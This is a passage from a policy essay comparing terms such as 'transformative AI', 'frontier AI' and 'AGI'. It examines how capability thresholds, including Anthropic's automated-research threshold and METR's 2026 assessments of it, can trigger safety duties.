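"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* quotes two definitions. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires AI to bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra's, from 2020, requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. If growth rose from 3% a year to 30%, for example, the economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

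The term "transformative AI" suits research on how AI might change society, partly because many narrow systems together could qualify. It is a poor trigger for policy, because an industrial revolution is hard to recognise with confidence until it has happened. Growth can also be the wrong measure, since an AI that killed everyone would be transformative in any ordinary sense but would not raise output. Toner mentions that some people who have studied the question expect huge changes that economic statistics may not show, so she prefers indicators such as energy use.

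"Powerful AI" means very little without a description such as Dario Amodei's, though it can still indicate a general direction. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of its principles for Claude, in which the company argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. This argument does not depend on where powerful AI begins. But the guide to policy terms warns that "powerful" may sound exciting as well as frightening, and so encourage a race.

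"Frontier AI" usually means the most advanced models at a given time. The term doesn't require comparing models with people, and lawmakers can attach a compute threshold to it, as California and New York did. But a model stops being a frontier model when a better one appears, even though its capabilities haven't changed. It may become more dangerous as more people can afford to run it. A 2023 paper on regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the same guide, avoids this problem by defining frontier models as highly capable ones that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". By that definition, an old model that can help make a weapon remains a frontier model even after better ones appear. Lawmakers who use the term need to specify which meaning they intend.

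Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a research goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that could learn to exceed humans at anything important. They hold that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They argue that the definition in OpenAI's charter is not assessable, because judging performance at most valuable work would take an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own term has much the same problem. The speed at which an AI learns one task is easy to measure, but nobody can show that it could learn "anything important" without a list of important things, which would also keep growing. This is tolerable in a term meant to give researchers something to aim at, but it makes the term useless to a regulator.

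### How a capability threshold leads to a duty

Companies' safety policies take a narrower approach. Anthropic's began as an analogy with biology laboratories, which need stricter containment when they handle more dangerous microbes. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched dangerous AI abilities with the precautions they required.

Suppose a company names one such ability, guiding a biology student through producing a deadly virus. It decides in advance that a model with this ability needs strong filters and better protection against theft. It then tests each new model. Because tests can miss things, it sets a warning level somewhat below the point of real danger. If a model reaches that level, the company must put the precautions in place before releasing it.

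The company chose to test for this ability because it is dangerous, so a positive result indicates what to do. Finding that the same model was AGI would not show whether to improve its filters, its security or unemployment insurance.

The weakness of capability thresholds is that the companies bound by them also set them. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework", and it put three new versions into effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it also means that a company can change a threshold it is supposed to stay below. Aguilera Briones compares definitions written by companies with a stake in them to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if its technical content is good.

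### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds is for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. That is far more specific than "AGI" because it defines both what to measure and how much is enough, but deciding whether Anthropic had met it still took most of 2026.

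In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that had too small a sample, among other problems, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

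METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

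The answer depends a good deal on what is counted. The figures for code and for researchers' output come from a separate July note by METR (2026). They measure work done rather than progress in AI, so they do not directly test the threshold, but a company might still cite evidence of this sort.

| What has sped up | Estimate | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times | Yes |
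| Researchers' output, calculated from the code under standard assumptions | More than 2 times | Yes |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times, probably between 1.5 and 2.8 | Almost |
| The same, under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Depends on the analysis |
| All developers' models on the index | 1.4 times | No |
| The part of a twofold speed-up due to AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase | About 1.8 times | Not quite |

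Researchers have to choose and interpret experiments as well as write code, so eight times as much code produces less than eight times as much research. In one standard economic model, if coding had been half of the job, eight times as much code would produce about 2.8 (√8) times as much research.

In the last row, a doubling adds 1.0 times the old pace, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.8 times. So the answer also depends on whether the threshold refers to the whole speed-up or only the part AI caused.

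Anthropic's redactions make all of this hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk they posed was low. These judgments are consistent because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives.

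Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had written in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

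There is a good case for acting on expectations, because waiting until a threshold has been crossed can leave too little time to respond. But Anthropic's forecast rests largely on evidence that the public cannot see. A company allowed to rely on expectations also has a lot of freedom over when to announce that it has crossed a threshold. Its incentives are mixed, since a prospectus is a place to disclose risks, but investors may like to hear that progress is about to double.

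Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. A threshold ought to lead to this kind of action, but because the policy was voluntary, the decision remained Anthropic's.

So a specific term still required judgement, but on a narrower question. METR and Anthropic argued over whether a number was slightly above or below two, and could name the evidence that would change their minds. Brockman and his critics never narrowed their disagreement about "AGI" in this way or named the evidence that would change their minds.

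### Matching the alternatives to the four jobs

| Job | Most suitable alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Indicating a general direction | "Advanced AI", or a vivid description of what it could do | Listeners may imagine different systems |
| Naming a target for forecasts | A defined milestone, such as self-sufficient AI | Nobody may be sure exactly when it arrives |
| Setting the scope of a law | "Frontier AI" with a compute threshold, or a list of abilities | The threshold goes out of date, and the list may be incomplete |
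| Triggering a duty | A capability threshold that an outside body assesses | Someone still has to weigh uncertain evidence |

Levels and profiles do not have their own row. They work better as evidence for applying the other terms than as legal thresholds. A regulator can use the knowledge that a model is weak at monitoring its own thinking, for example, whatever the law calls the model.

The precision a trigger needs also depends on its consequences. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their plans once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. If officials conclude a few months too early that AI has reached this point, they hold some unnecessary meetings. A trigger for prison sentences needs a much clearer standard, so the loosely worded precursor characteristics in the Sanders–Casar bill are a serious problem.

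One objection to precise terms is that voters will not follow them. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summed up METR's finding in one line, that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. Anyone can understand that. Few people would read on to learn which index METR used or how including other companies' models affects the estimate. A campaign for a list of nine capability thresholds would probably attract fewer signatures than one against superintelligence.

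Public campaigns and statutes can use different words. Campaigners talk about drunk driving, while most American states set the limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Hardly any voters could explain how a laboratory measures that, but the campaign still succeeded. Milestones can be both vivid and precise. The question "Could the machines carry on if we all died?" would suit a public meeting and is quite close to Cotra's definition.

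The other objection, that a list covers only the abilities someone thought of, is harder to answer. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to have cognitive processes that humans lack, which a list of human faculties would miss. Morris and colleagues imagine a superintelligence that decodes thoughts from brain signals or communicates with animals. "AGI" and "superintelligence" at least cover abilities that nobody has foreseen.

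Drug laws have the same problem. When a government bans a list of substances, chemists slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result. Congress responded in 1986 by extending the law to drugs "substantially similar" to the worst ones on the list. That closed much of the gap, but chemists can no longer tell what is legal just by reading the list. Lawmakers who want a similar catch-all for AI could limit the harm by attaching only a mild duty to it, such as reporting any surprising and dangerous ability to a regulator, and keeping severe penalties for abilities the law names.
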